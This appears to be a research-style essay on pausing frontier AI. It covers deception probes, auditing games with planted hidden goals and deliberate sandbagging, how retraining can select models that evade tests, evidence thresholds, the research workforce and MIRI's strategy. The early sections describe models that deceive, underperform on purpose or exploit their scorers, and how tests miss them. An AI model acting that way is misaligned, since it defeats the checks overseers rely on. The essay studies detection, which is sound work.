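This is impressive, but deception may be rare. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, a million answers contain 100 deceptive ones. The probe would find at least 95 of them, along with about 10,000 false alarms. Investigators could check the flagged answers during a pause, and a few confirmed lies would be enough to fail a model. More seriously, probes trained on lies that researchers arranged might not recognise a model's own long-term deception. Developers also can't use the same probe freely in training, because the model may learn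 to deceive in ways the probe misses.

### Hidden faults that auditors must find

Researchers can check their tests for misalignment by deliberately training a misaligned model and seeing whether auditors who haven't been told what is wrong with it can find out. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in the systems that score AI answers. It added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, because it had learned that the scorers liked chocolate. Three of four teams discovered the hidden goal. The team that failed could only talk to the model, without access to its weights or training data.

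*AuditBench* (2026) does this on a larger scale, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and don't admit it when asked. An AI agent audited them with various tools. Its success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, and models with extra training against confessing were harder to audit. Tools that worked well when researchers tested them separately did not always help the agent.

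An inability argument depends on distinguishing models that hide an ability from models that lack it. For the AI Security Institute's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Jordan Taylor and colleagues had one team train models to underperform deliberately, and a second team could not reliably tell them from models that were simply weak. Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of the deliberate underperformers, but it sometimes improved the weak models too.

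These experiments measure a detection rate, which almost no other evidence about alignment provides, but only for faults that people planted. Anthropic points out that a team's failure to sneak a misaligned model past the tests is only indirect evidence of safety, because the team can try only a few of the many ways a model could be misaligned. Anthropic also says it has seen essentially no naturally misaligned model that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. That is mildly reassuring, but the tests would not have revealed such a model if it existed.

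Repeated testing creates another problem. If developers keep retraining until a model passes, they may select one that evades the tests. Suppose there is an even chance that alignment is easy, so that half of all training attempts give a safe model, or hard, so that only 1% do. The tests catch 95% of misaligned models and never reject a safe one. The chance that the model which finally passes is misaligned then depends on how many earlier attempts failed:

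| Failed attempts before the model that passed | Chance that it is misaligned |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13% |
| 3 | 41% |
| 10 | 82% |

The tests are equally good in each row. The failures suggest that alignment is hard, and if it is, most of the models that pass will be misaligned ones that the tests missed. Developers learn from each failure, which helps, but they may also learn how to get a model through the tests without aligning it. Anthropic thinks excellent and varied tests might stay reliable for thousands of rounds, whereas two or three tests might become unreliable after a handful. An exit condition should therefore count the failed attempts as well as the final pass, and developers should withhold some tests until the end.

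### Predictions made before training

If researchers understood alignment, they could predict how a model would behave before training it. They can already do something like this for capabilities. OpenAI used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to forecast GPT-4's final error in predicting text.

*Persona Vectors* (2025), from researchers working with Anthropic, is a promising start on predicting behaviour. The team found directions in a model's internal activity that corresponded to malice, flattery and making up facts. Before training a model, they measured how strongly the training data pointed in one of these directions and used that to predict how the model's character would change. The predictions correlated well with the results. But the models had only seven or eight billion weights, and the researchers already knew which traits to look for.

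A pause would allow a stricter version, in which researchers publish their predictions, someone else trains the model, and a third group scores the results. Rival theories should give the predictions very different probabilities. Suppose a theory gives each of ten predictions a 90% chance and its rival gives each a 50% chance. If all ten come true, the evidence favours the theory by about 357 to 1. If the rival had given each an 85% chance, the same result would favour the theory by less than 2 to 1.

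Publishing predictions in advance is probably the best answer to the worry that researchers are fooling themselves, since they can't adjust the predictions afterwards. It would also work under a halt like MIRI's, where researchers could use very small models to predict results for larger ones that stay below the limit. They couldn't test a prediction about the first model beyond the limit until someone built it, but there would be some reason to trust a theory that had correctly predicted every smaller step.

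### What theory could add

A theorem can cover cases that nobody has tested, which makes theory attractive for a system that people might get only one chance to align. In a debate, a dishonest debater can sometimes win by building an argument so complicated that its opponent knows it contains a mistake but can't find it. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a form of debate and proved that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win it without needing much more computing power than the dishonest one.

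The result supports the idea behind the British institute's sketch, but it does not show that training will produce a debater that plays the honest strategy. It also assumes that small errors in judging parts of an argument do not change the final answer much, which may not be true of many hard questions about superintelligence. Researchers would also have to show that an honest answer in a debate leads to safe behaviour outside it.

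Anthropic gives theory low priority because it expects human-level systems within a few years and thinks a definitive solution could easily take many more. That is reasonable without a pause, but a ten-year pause would remove much of the reason for it. Researchers would have time to try theoretical approaches that might fail, as MIRI's did before 2020, and to check their partial results against real models. The best evidence would be a theory that explains why a training method works, supported by experiments that could have proved the theory wrong.

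### Two ways to get the decision wrong

Resuming too early could kill everyone, leaving nobody to correct the mistake, while never resuming would forgo whatever good superintelligence could do. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) quotes Altman and his co-author Greg Brockman as saying they would "rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders humanity's control". They did not say how sure they would have to be that humanity would keep control before they built it.

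Setting a very strict standard does not avoid the problem. Suppose a safe model has a 5% chance of failing any one test by accident, independently of the others. It has a 60% chance of passing ten tests, but only an 8% chance of passing fifty. If a single failure kept the pause in place and nobody could clear a false alarm, adding more tests would eventually make the pause permanent. An exit condition therefore needs a procedure for investigating failures, with rules about who may overturn a failed result.

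The choice is usually between resuming now and working for another year. Carlsmith's figure for the danger to an average individual from other causes is 0.75% a year. Using that figure in the calculation at the beginning, if another year of work would remove all the risk from AI, waiting is better whenever that risk is above 0.75%. If another year would remove only a tenth of the risk, waiting is better only when the risk is above about 7%. With his figure of 0.1% for civilisation as a whole, the thresholds are 0.1% and about 1%.

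By this reasoning, people should accept more risk when research has nearly stopped making progress, which many people will find perverse. Someone who finds a 7% chance of extinction intolerable has to either reject the assumption that humanity will eventually build superintelligence or give future generations more weight, as in the figures for civilisation. Scher and colleagues reject a 10% risk outright.

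### How much proof is enough

People who agree on an acceptable risk may still disagree about how strong the evidence must be, because they start from different estimates of how hard alignment is. The strength of a test result is the chance that a safe system would produce it divided by the chance that a dangerous one would. If safe systems always pass a test and dangerous ones pass a tenth of the time, passing has a strength of 10. The table gives the strength needed to bring various starting estimates of risk down to an acceptable level.

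| Chance of catastrophe before the evidence | To get to 7% | To get to 1% | To get to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | None needed | 2 | 20 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 11 | 111 |
| 20% | 3 | 25 | 250 |
| 50% | 13 | 99 | 999 |
| 95% | 252 | 1,900 | 19,000 |

Real estimates cover much of this range. Belrose estimated 1–2%. Scher and colleagues cite 20% from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and 10–25% from Amodei, though both figures are for AI catastrophes more generally. Yudkowsky and Soares would be near the bottom of the table for anything built with present methods.

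A decent set of tests is enough for someone who starts at 2%, but it can't be enough for someone who starts at 95%. With a 10% chance of a shared flaw, as in the earlier example of ten tests for scheming, the combined strength of the tests can't exceed 10. A perfect result would lower the 2% estimate to 0.2%, but the 95% estimate only to 66%.

Pessimists therefore need several kinds of evidence that are unlikely to fail together. If interpretability, auditing experiments and a record of successful predictions each had a strength of 10 and were independent, their combined strength would be 1,000. That would lower a starting probability of 50% to 0.1%, and one of 95% to about 2%. But all three might share a flaw, for example if researchers had the wrong idea of what misalignment looks like in a superintelligence.

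No body running a pause could satisfy everyone in the table. Requiring evidence with a strength of 19,000 would keep development stopped long after most experts thought it was safe to resume, while people like Yudkowsky would see a requirement of 20 as gambling with everyone's lives. But before the tests begin, the body could at least ask both sides how likely a dangerous system would be to pass each one. Auditing experiments can check some of those answers, so there would be less to argue about once the results came in.

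## Who would do the research during a pause

Few people now do the research that could produce several independent kinds of evidence. During a pause, they could get help from company staff who currently make models more capable, from universities and from government institutes. AI systems could run many of the experiments, but people would still have to choose the problems and judge the answers.

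### How many researchers there are

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the best public count, found about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety, up from an estimated 300 in 2022. The table groups entries by type of employer.

| Employer | Researchers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier companies (Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15, Meta 5) | 90 | 15% |
| Universities | About 130 | 22% |
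| Governments, almost entirely Britain's AI Security Institute | About 50 | 8% |
| Nonprofits, start-ups and training programmes | About 330 | 55% |

Each entry is partly a guess based on staff pages, LinkedIn and published work. One reader noted that earlier counts had proved too low and suggested the true number might be 50–100% higher, or 900 to 1,200.

The company figures depend heavily on what counts as safety work. In a rough count for Bloomberg, Olson (2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*) found 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, according to *Safety's rounding error*. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, where the other count was 15. Olson's column doesn't define "safety", so her figure may include people who moderate content or write policy. The count of 15 is close to Yo Shavit's estimate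 that about 20 OpenAI researchers work on the deeper alignment problems.

MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have 5,000 technical staff, which is about eight for every full-time safety researcher, or four if the higher count of safety researchers is right. The gap is probably widening. The number of safety researchers has grown by about 21% a year, and a commenter on the count guessed that the number working on capabilities grows by 30–40%. At 35%, the ratio would rise from eight to one to about 14 to one in five years.

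Growing at 21% a year, the safety field would take eleven years to reach 5,000 people. If the pause were shorter, most of the extra researchers would have to come from AI companies' capability teams.

### Whether capability researchers can change field

Anthropic's transfers during its training delay show that a company can move dozens of technical staff to safety and security work within weeks. Some of this work suits them well. For example, someone who has built training environments for reinforcement learning knows where the loopholes are likely to be, and could start on Shavit's experiments on reward hacking almost immediately. The transfers don't show whether the same people would be good at inventing alignment methods or noticing that a test measures the wrong thing.

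OpenAI's reorganisation is harder to interpret. In July 2026 its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left and the company put safety and research under one vice president (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes (covered in Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Merging the departments could bring capability researchers into safety work or pull safety researchers into meeting product deadlines, and the organisation chart would not show which had happened.

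Newcomers also need supervision. Safety organisations attract many talented junior researchers but lack senior people to guide them. Suppose that half of the 5,000 changed field, that a fifth of established safety researchers could each train five newcomers at a time, and that training took a year. The field could then double every year, starting from 600, and the last of the 2,500 newcomers would not begin training until the third year. Most of them could do only familiar engineering work in a six-week pause, but they could contribute much more in a pause of several years.

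In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a conversation published on LessWrong in August 2026, an Anima Labs researcher who goes by antra doubts that putting more people on alignment will solve it. Antra has seen well-funded disciplines decline because their results did not hold outside the laboratory.

### What they would need

The table shows who controls the main things that researchers need, and what would happen to each under MIRI's draft halt.

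| Need | Who controls it | Under the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the best models | The companies that trained them | Existing models stay legal, but nothing makes companies share them |
| Computing power | Mostly large companies | Small clusters stay free, and larger ones come under inspection |
| Money | Companies, governments and donors | The agreement creates no fund for alignment research |
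| Security clearance | Governments | Researchers need it for any work that a government classifies |

Lack of access to model weights is the most serious obstacle for outsiders. When auditors searched a model for a hidden goal in 2025, the only team that failed was the one without access to its weights or training data. Kwa and another participant in his online discussion disagreed about whether a pause would solve this. The other participant expected many organisations to get the latest models quickly and work on making them safe, partly because safer models would be worth a lot of money. Kwa asked how anyone could share the models for safety research without also enabling capability research.

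Supervised access would be a reasonable compromise. Researchers could visit a secure site, study the weights there and take away only their results. METR's staff at Anthropic already work similarly.

Computing power might become easier to get. If large training runs stopped, companies would have spare chips, which they could lend to alignment researchers or use to serve more customers. Many useful experiments need very little computing power. Giving each of the 600 researchers the largest cluster that wouldn't have to be declared under MIRI's draft would cost roughly $300 million at 2025 prices.

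Salaries would cost more than that if many people changed fields. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid Claude's human competitors, 2,500 full-time researchers would cost about $750 million a year. Companies could afford this while they kept selling access to existing models, but their revenue might fall during a long halt. Rivals could catch up with the best permitted model and undercut its price, and investors who had paid for rapid growth might leave. Kwa suggests that a company might have to fire three-quarters of its staff and run open-source models for customers. Such a company would struggle to keep paying for research that might take decades.

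Requiring security clearances would exclude some good researchers. The United States generally grants clearances only to its own citizens, while alignment researchers come from many countries. An international pause would therefore need its own vetting system, or would have to involve very little secret research.

### The centre that paid Soviet weapons scientists

If companies dismissed thousands of capability researchers, governments would have good reason to find them other work. Governments faced a similar problem in 1991, when the collapse of the Soviet Union left weapons scientists with little or no pay. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in November 1992 to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. Scientists proposed peaceful projects, their own government approved the projects, and the countries funding the centre chose which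 to support. The centre paid the scientists directly.

The International Science and Technology Center took 16 months to open because of a conflict between the Russian president and parliament. Alessi and Lehman (1998), in their favourable account *Science in the Pursuit of Peace*, explain that the staff used the delay to write procedures and prepare projects. When the board first met in March 1994, it could immediately approve work for thousands of people. Governments that expect a halt could also have projects and contracts ready before it begins. The center's 16-month delay was far longer than any of the company pauses of 2026.

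By the end of 2017, more than 76,000 scientists had received grants totalling $569 million, or about $7,500 each, according to the *Fact Sheets* of the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC). GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), an audit for the US Congress, covers both the ISTC, then in Moscow, and a sister centre in Kyiv. In 2000, about 6,500 senior weapons scientists, out of an estimated 30,000 to 75,000, worked on projects with American funding. Three-quarters of them spent four and a half months or less on that work. The State Department knew little about what they did for the rest of the year, and four Russian military institutes for biological weapons had not submitted any proposals.

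The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) judged that the centre had made the world safer, although it acknowledged that most of the scientists kept their jobs at weapons institutes and might have continued some weapons research. Schweitzer, the centre's first director, wrote in *Swords into Market Shares* (2000) that few scientists had sold their secrets, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories for other work, such as trading or handyman jobs. Nobody can say how many would have sold their secrets without the centre.

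A survey of 602 Russian scientists offers somewhat better evidence. Ball and Gerber used it in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* to examine whether Western aid reduced the danger. An earlier paper on the survey, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, reports that about 20% would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran. Scientists with Western grants were significantly less willing, while Russian grants made no difference. The survey measured only what scientists said they would consider, and those who sought Western grants may already have preferred Western colleagues. Still, the difference between the two kinds of grant suggests that contact with foreign scientists may matter as well as money.

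AI researchers would be much harder to keep occupied than Russian nuclear scientists were. The centre paid senior scientists $20 to $22 a day, about five times the average Russian wage, when their old employers could hardly pay them. During a pause, funders would have to compete with some of the richest companies in the world. An AI researcher can also make progress with a small number of chips, while a nuclear scientist who goes abroad needs a government with uranium.

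The centre also had an easier job than a research programme would have during a pause. It mainly had to keep scientists away from weapons, so research on cancer drugs counted as a success even if no drug resulted. Research during a pause would need to produce answers to a particular problem, alignment, and the work that might provide them is close to the work the halt forbids. If capability researchers worked on alignment for four months a year and nobody knew what they did for the other eight, the halt could be at serious risk of failing.

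Funding meant to redirect experts can even increase their number. Digges (2008) reports that auditors of a similar programme at the US Department of Energy found that many recipients were too young to have worked on Soviet weapons, and that some of the money was helping Russia and Ukraine train new scientists. A fund that paid people generously to give up capability research could make it a more attractive career, so it should pay only people who were working in the field before governments announced the fund.

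### Who gains if development resumes

A company that wants to resume would normally produce much of the evidence that resuming is safe. Kwa expects companies to mislead the government about safety by default, either to end the pause or to get ahead of their rivals. Another participant in his discussion thought frontier companies were a poor place for safety research because, during a pause, they would have the strongest habit of building larger models and the most money to make by resuming. A third participant replied that their staff would also have the most relevant skills and a head start of several months in working with the best models.

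There is good reason not to let the companies that do the research also judge it. A company's wish to resume development is useful if the company must first pass a test it can't influence, because it then has to make its models safer. If it also chooses the test or decides which results to report, it has an easier way to resume than making its models safer.

*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* is more about people who would break a pause. Antra argues that the rewards for cheating would be enormous, and that AI is useful even to someone who keeps it secret, whereas weapons of mass destruction are useful mostly as a threat. Antra doubts that governments could control training for more than three or four years. In the comments, a critic of pauses adds that many talented people don't try to compete with the frontier companies because they have no hope of catching up. If governments stopped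 those companies, some of these people might join secret projects.

A supporter of a pause answered that nobody can hide a data centre that uses several gigawatts of power, and that talented people can do well by finding applications for existing AI. This argument is convincing for very large training runs, but less so for research on more efficient methods, which needs far fewer chips. If three-quarters of the 5,000 technical staff lost their jobs and one in fifty of those joined a secret project, the project would gain 75 experts. Paying the staff who lost their jobs to do other work would be one of the cheaper ways to protect a pause.

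Antra also thinks that politics would make ending a pause almost impossible, and that sensible people would foresee this. Researchers who agreed would have little reason to leave well-paid jobs for work intended to end the pause. A commenter instead expected people to want to resume development once they had real grounds to trust AI. Publishing an exit condition would help recruit researchers by showing them what their work could achieve. The conversation left its author, who had supported a pause, more wary of one but still in favour of keeping the option available and drafting the rules in advance.

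### What Kwa would ask of a company

Kwa has set out what he would want from a company that claimed to be ready for a pause:

- Its leaders choose safety research well and actually control the company's research, or leave it to thoughtful team leads with enough resources. They understand that hard alignment problems may still appear and require new approaches.
- It shows that it would help to govern the pause.
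- It can spend more than half its computing power on safety and move more than half its capability researchers to worthwhile safety projects.
- Those researchers do not continue capability research in other ways, or leave to do it at a start-up.
- As a pause approaches, the company raises the share of its work devoted to safety above 10% and plans for the pause every day.

He gives the last condition because a sudden jump from 2% to 50% would be chaotic and waste a lot of effort. By Olson's count, safety staff made up 3.4% of the workforce at the four companies in March 2026, much closer to 2% than to 10%. A company might also report a large safety share by relabelling its staff, so an outsider would need to see what they work on.

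One participant in the discussion liked the conditions but would insist only on the rule against continuing capability research, because without it the pause would exist in name only. The participant would not insist on the others, because people inside a company know more about its situation.

### Three ways to organise the work

AI companies' own research teams could start soonest because they already have the model weights, chips and staff, and nobody would have to move confidential data. They are the natural choice for a pause of a few weeks, when an outside group would barely have time to set up its computers. In a longer pause, the companies' interest in resuming development and the possible fall in their revenue both become more serious problems.

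An international laboratory could bring together models and researchers from several companies, and it would make no money from releasing the next model. Governments could give it the computing power that companies no longer needed for training. The history of the ISTC suggests that such a laboratory might open late and depend on its members' goodwill. The centre was founded to support Russian scientists, but by 2018 Russia was no longer on its list of members. A single laboratory could also settle on one approach to alignment and neglect the others, and a theft from it would expose several companies' weights at once.

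Independent groups are more likely to try different approaches and to find one another's mistakes. More than half of safety researchers already work at nonprofits, start-ups and training programmes, so governments could expand grants to these organisations without founding new ones. Independent groups would still need access to model weights, and a small team might struggle to run experiments that require thousands of chips.

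A long pause would probably need all three. Companies could continue the engineering under inspection, the laboratory could hold the most sensitive models, and independent groups could use those models to check everyone's results. At first, company staff would have to teach the others how the models work.

If funding for the laboratory and the independent groups ended with the pause, they would have a reason to keep finding problems, just as companies would have a reason to overlook them. Governments could reduce this temptation by promising grants of, say, ten years that continued whether or not development resumed. The researchers would still have plenty of work after the pause, because the first new models would need testing too.

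## Whether campaigning for a pause and doing research compete

Alignment researchers are scarce, and some of them would also make good campaigners. If they spend a year writing a book for the public or meeting legislators, they lose a year of research, and a donor can't spend the same dollar on both research and campaigning. Research might also work against a pause if it makes companies that keep building look responsible. But campaigners need evidence that researchers produce, and researchers need the time a pause would give them.

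### MIRI's change of course

MIRI has made this choice more openly than any other organisation. According to its website, Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. He soon realised that such an AI would not automatically share human values, and the institute turned to alignment. From 2013 it worked mainly on mathematical foundations, and in 2017 it added a programme that involved more engineering. Soares wrote in 2020 that this programme had "largely failed".

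In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI explains why it began to put policy and communications ahead of research in 2023. It had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's call for a shutdown was the most-visited page on TIME's website for a week. MIRI still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan it knew of looked worse.

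In June 2024 MIRI parted with its Agent Foundations team, which studied the mathematics of goals and reasoning. A reader commenting on the newsletter that announced this (MIRI 2024) objected that a pause is worth having only if people use the added time for something definite. The reader added that even if the plan was to leave alignment to more intelligent people born later, those people would want as much earlier work as possible. A MIRI staff member replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and would probably sponsor more, but that its leaders had too little hope for the Agent Foundations research. By December 2025 MIRI described its remaining technical work as "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research".

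Lisa Thiergart of MIRI did not agree with the change. She wrote in a footnote to the strategy update that research was the institute's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term. She wanted more experiments and more work on safety standards, aimed at regulators, government science advisers and decision-makers at AI companies.

A commenter also thought MIRI had given up on theory too early. The commenter guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. If so, their failure is weak evidence that the problem is too hard, particularly as conceptual breakthroughs often come suddenly. The criticism is fair, but the lack of progress also gives donors little reason to expect a breakthrough before a deadline.

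### Money and skills

Within MIRI, campaigning replaced research. MIRI (2025) reports that the institute spent $5.4–7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024 and about $7.1 million in 2025. The change therefore did not come with a much larger budget. For 2026, the institute planned to spend about $8 million, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, mostly about governance. One staff member said that funding MIRI used to produce alignment publications and now produces governance work and a book.

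It is harder to tell whether campaigns take money from research across the whole field. MIRI did not know whether its past donors would fund advocacy. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that its fundraiser at the end of 2025 raised $1.8 million from about 350 donors and another $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. New donors gave 38% of the $1.8 million. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, then gave $10 million, and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. Campaigning can evidently attract money, but almost four-fifths of the money came from these last two donors, and nobody knows what they would otherwise have funded.

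Several researchers who left MIRI applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund through a new network and received relatively little, according to a comment under the newsletter. Another commenter had expected the split to help them, because funders who disliked MIRI's politics could now support the research separately. The same fund later gave MIRI its $1.6 million, but this doesn't prove that the researchers lost money to advocacy. The fund may have shared MIRI's doubts about the researchers' programme.

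Funders can afford more than one approach. Kairos, which helps people into AI safety careers, has raised $50 million for two years from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Per year, that is about three times what MIRI planned to spend in 2026.

Campaigning and research also need different skills, so they compete less for people. When MIRI changed course, one reader warned that staff recruited for their technical knowledge might lack outreach skills. In its communications strategy, MIRI admitted that it was relatively new to this work and was probably making mistakes. It has since looked for people with policy experience, clear writers and effective spokespeople, few of whom would otherwise be developing alignment methods.

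MIRI's communications team had about seven full-time members in late 2025, while about 600 people do technical safety research. But the team included Yudkowsky and Soares, who had led MIRI's research. Most of what research loses to campaigning is therefore the work of a few people who might have been unusually good at research. Even that loss is small if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of ability.

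### What researchers give a campaign

Campaigning may take little of a researcher's time. When PauseAI US took volunteers to meet congressional staff in 2026, the attendee from MIRI found that pairs worked well, with one person explaining the AI and the other the policy. An engineer could explain the AI for an afternoon and return to work the next day.

Researchers can also make news in a way that full-time campaigners can't. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he feared that leading companies were racing irresponsibly towards superintelligence. According to a summary in OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), Anthropic's alignment lead echoed his concerns and admitted that the company had no clear solution. The newsletter *AI 185 Preference Cascade* says that people had already begun to admit publicly that AI might kill everyone,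 and that Coxon's resignation turned this "into an avalanche". His warning carried weight because he had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI. He can't repeat those resignations, but the alignment lead helped make the same case without leaving.

Credibility with other researchers also matters after a pause begins. One commenter on MIRI's newsletter predicted that if the technical community considered MIRI discredited, many AI researchers would respond to an American ban by taking jobs abroad instead of retraining. The commenter wanted MIRI to spend more time answering its informed critics. Another commenter thought MIRI should put policymakers new to the subject first, because they ask different questions and can change the law.

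Some researchers value the focus on technical alignment for its effect on the AI safety movement. Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, wrote in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that this focus was one of the really good things about the movement until recently.

### A simple model of the choice

The value of each kind of work depends on how likely a pause is. Let *p* be the chance of a pause, *q* the chance that AI turns out safely if there is one, and *r* the chance that it turns out safely without one. The overall chance of success is

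*pq* + (1 − *p*)*r*.

Suppose *p* is the chance of a pause, *q* is the chance of success with a pause, and *r* is the chance of success without one. Raising *p* by one percentage point adds *q* − *r* percentage points to the overall chance of success. Raising *q* by one point adds *p* points, and raising *r* by one point adds 1 − *p* points. The table uses invented numbers, with *p* at 10% and *q* at 30%.

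| Change | Gain if *r* = 0 | Gain if *r* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A pause becomes one point more likely | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Success in a pause becomes one point more likely | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Success with or without a pause becomes one point more likely | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Someone who thinks success is impossible without a pause will probably say that no research can achieve the result in the last row. For that person, a point of *p* is worth three times as much as a point of *q*. Someone who thinks research could help with or without a pause will value research much more.

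Research that is useful only in a pause complements campaigning. If campaigners raised the chance of a pause from 10% to 50%, each point of *q* would be worth five times as much. Research that is useful only without a pause is a substitute for campaigning. The same rise in *p* would cut the value of a point of *r* from 0.009 to 0.005, and as *r* rises towards *q*, campaigning for a pause becomes less valuable. If *r* is greater than *q*, as Belrose's argument implies, campaigning does harm. One member of MIRI's staff accepted that the case for a pause depends on the prospects for research without one, writing that they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention" without the premise that researchers won't solve alignment in time.

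An individual's choice should depend on how far their own effort would move each number. If their research would raise *q* and *r* equally, and *r* is 0.1, campaigning is the better choice only if they could move *p* more than five times as far as their research would move *q* and *r*. If *r* is zero and the research would help only in a pause, moving *p* a third as far as the research would move *q* is enough. A persuasive writer and a gifted mathematician could therefore agree on every number in the table and rightly choose different work.

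Nobody has measured these effects. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) cites a survey of people's views before and after a talk by Soares at Harvard as evidence that the talk worked, but securing a treaty takes much more than changing an audience's views. It is just as hard to estimate how much research output raises the chance of success.

Another commenter on MIRI's newsletter made a simpler argument for doing both. On this view, the aim is to maximise the length of the delay multiplied by the rate of progress on alignment, so if either is zero, the product is zero. If both started at zero and each person added a fixed amount to one of them, the best division would put half the people on each, however effective a campaigner was compared with a researcher. In fact neither starts at zero, and the next person should usually go wherever the existing effort is weaker.

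The order of campaigning and research matters too. If today's 600 researchers worked through a 20-year pause, they would do 12,000 person-years of research, and a year's work beforehand would add only 5%. Before a one-year pause, the same year of work would double the total. People who expect a pause of decades can therefore campaign first and leave most of the research until later, but those who expect a short pause need the research to be well under way before it begins.

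### Research that makes building look responsible

So far, the model assumes that research does not affect the chance of a pause. *What just happened?*, by someone who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues that alignment research gave companies a respectable reason to build more powerful AI.

According to the essay, Amodei justified building larger language models at OpenAI partly by saying that alignment researchers needed models good enough to discuss human values. Researchers then trained those models with human feedback, which made them easier to use. WebGPT, which could look things up online, attracted people who cared about alignment because access to facts might make a model more honest. Its code and methods fed into ChatGPT, whose success drew many billions of dollars into AI.

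The essay is especially critical of "overhang" arguments, which hold that faster progress now is safer because it uses up the easy improvements and leaves less room for a sudden jump later. People applied the argument to whichever part of AI development they worked on, such as investment, algorithms or public awareness, and assumed that something else would limit progress, but nothing will if every part speeds up.

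Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, has argued that ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead. The essay disputes this, citing OpenAI's finding that feedback training led people to prefer a small model to one over a hundred times its size. Neither view can be tested directly, and the essay's author does not claim to be confident that faster AI progress has been bad for the world. But the record is a good reason to distrust a researcher who says that a project that also makes AI more useful is really for safety.

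The objection is much weaker against research that companies can't easily sell. The essay's author is now enthusiastic about agent foundations, the kind of theory MIRI stopped supporting, as a way to understand neural networks well enough to align them.

How much the loss of respectability matters depends on *r*. If *r* is 0.1 in the model, research that raises both *q* and *r* by one point is worthwhile unless it makes a pause about five points less likely. If *r* is zero and the research helps only in a pause, making a pause a third of a point less likely cancels the benefit. This helps explain why people who think alignment is hopeless without a pause are so hostile to research that gives companies good publicity.

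Funding makes it harder to tell whose interests the research serves. A commenter on *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* complained that one of Meta's co-founders, Dustin Moskovitz, funded much of the community, and that many of its influential members had financial or personal ties to AI companies. Such ties may well discourage criticism, but they don't always prevent it, since the $10 million from Moskovitz went to an organisation that wants those companies to stop.

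### Problems that alignment would leave

*We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (2025) makes a different case for campaigning, based on problems that would remain even if researchers solved alignment. These include misuse, mass unemployment, the welfare of AI systems and animals, and the possibility that people give a superintelligence the wrong moral aims. The essay argues that research will not solve these problems in time if transformative AI arrives within a decade. Some are philosophical questions of a kind that has seen little progress in 300 years, and failing to solve any one of the problems could be catastrophic.

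The number of problems matters. Suppose success requires solving eight problems, each with an independent 50% chance of being solved. The overall chance of success is then 0.4%. Research that raised the chance for one problem to 60% would increase the overall chance only to about 0.5%. A pause that raised all eight to 60% would increase it to 1.7%, which is still poor but more than three times the chance with the research alone.

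The essay considers four alternatives to working on each problem directly:

- Researchers could look for work that helps with all the problems at once. This has quickly diminishing returns, because at some point people have to choose a strategy.
- Governments could pause frontier AI until the problems are solved.
- Companies could build human-level AI and use it to solve the problems before anyone builds superintelligence. But AI will probably be better at AI research than at philosophy, so capabilities may run ahead. The plan would probably need a pause later anyway.
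- Researchers could try to make a superintelligence that solves philosophical problems and acts on the answers. Nobody knows how to train an AI to do philosophy better than the best humans, since nobody can reliably judge the results.

The essay concludes that a pause is the best answer. Companies are at least working on alignment, but they mostly ignore the other problems, so there is less hope of solving those without a pause. It admits that a pause might not help much, because most people don't care about some of these problems either, and an aligned superintelligence might handle them better than humans would.

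One commenter replied that a superintelligence with good values would solve the remaining problems itself. The essay's author answered that people use "alignment" to mean either making an AI act ethically or making it do what people want. Almost everyone works on the second, the author said, and a superintelligence aligned only in that sense could carry out its owners' moral mistakes.

Despite its title, the essay makes a stronger case about the order of work than against research. A pause can't solve a philosophical problem unless somebody works on it. Another commenter pointed out that at least half a dozen companies and a dozen governments could each afford to hire 10,000 philosophers and social scientists to do that work, and none has done so. Campaigners who accept the essay's argument would therefore need to ask for funding for the work as well as a pause.

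### Working at a frontier company

The conflict is hardest for people who do safety research at a company they want to pause. Their work might make the next model less dangerous, but also easier to sell. They can see evidence that outsiders can't, but they depend on the company for that access and for their salary. Commenters on the LessWrong post *Should safety researchers quit frontier labs?* debated the question in autumn 2026.

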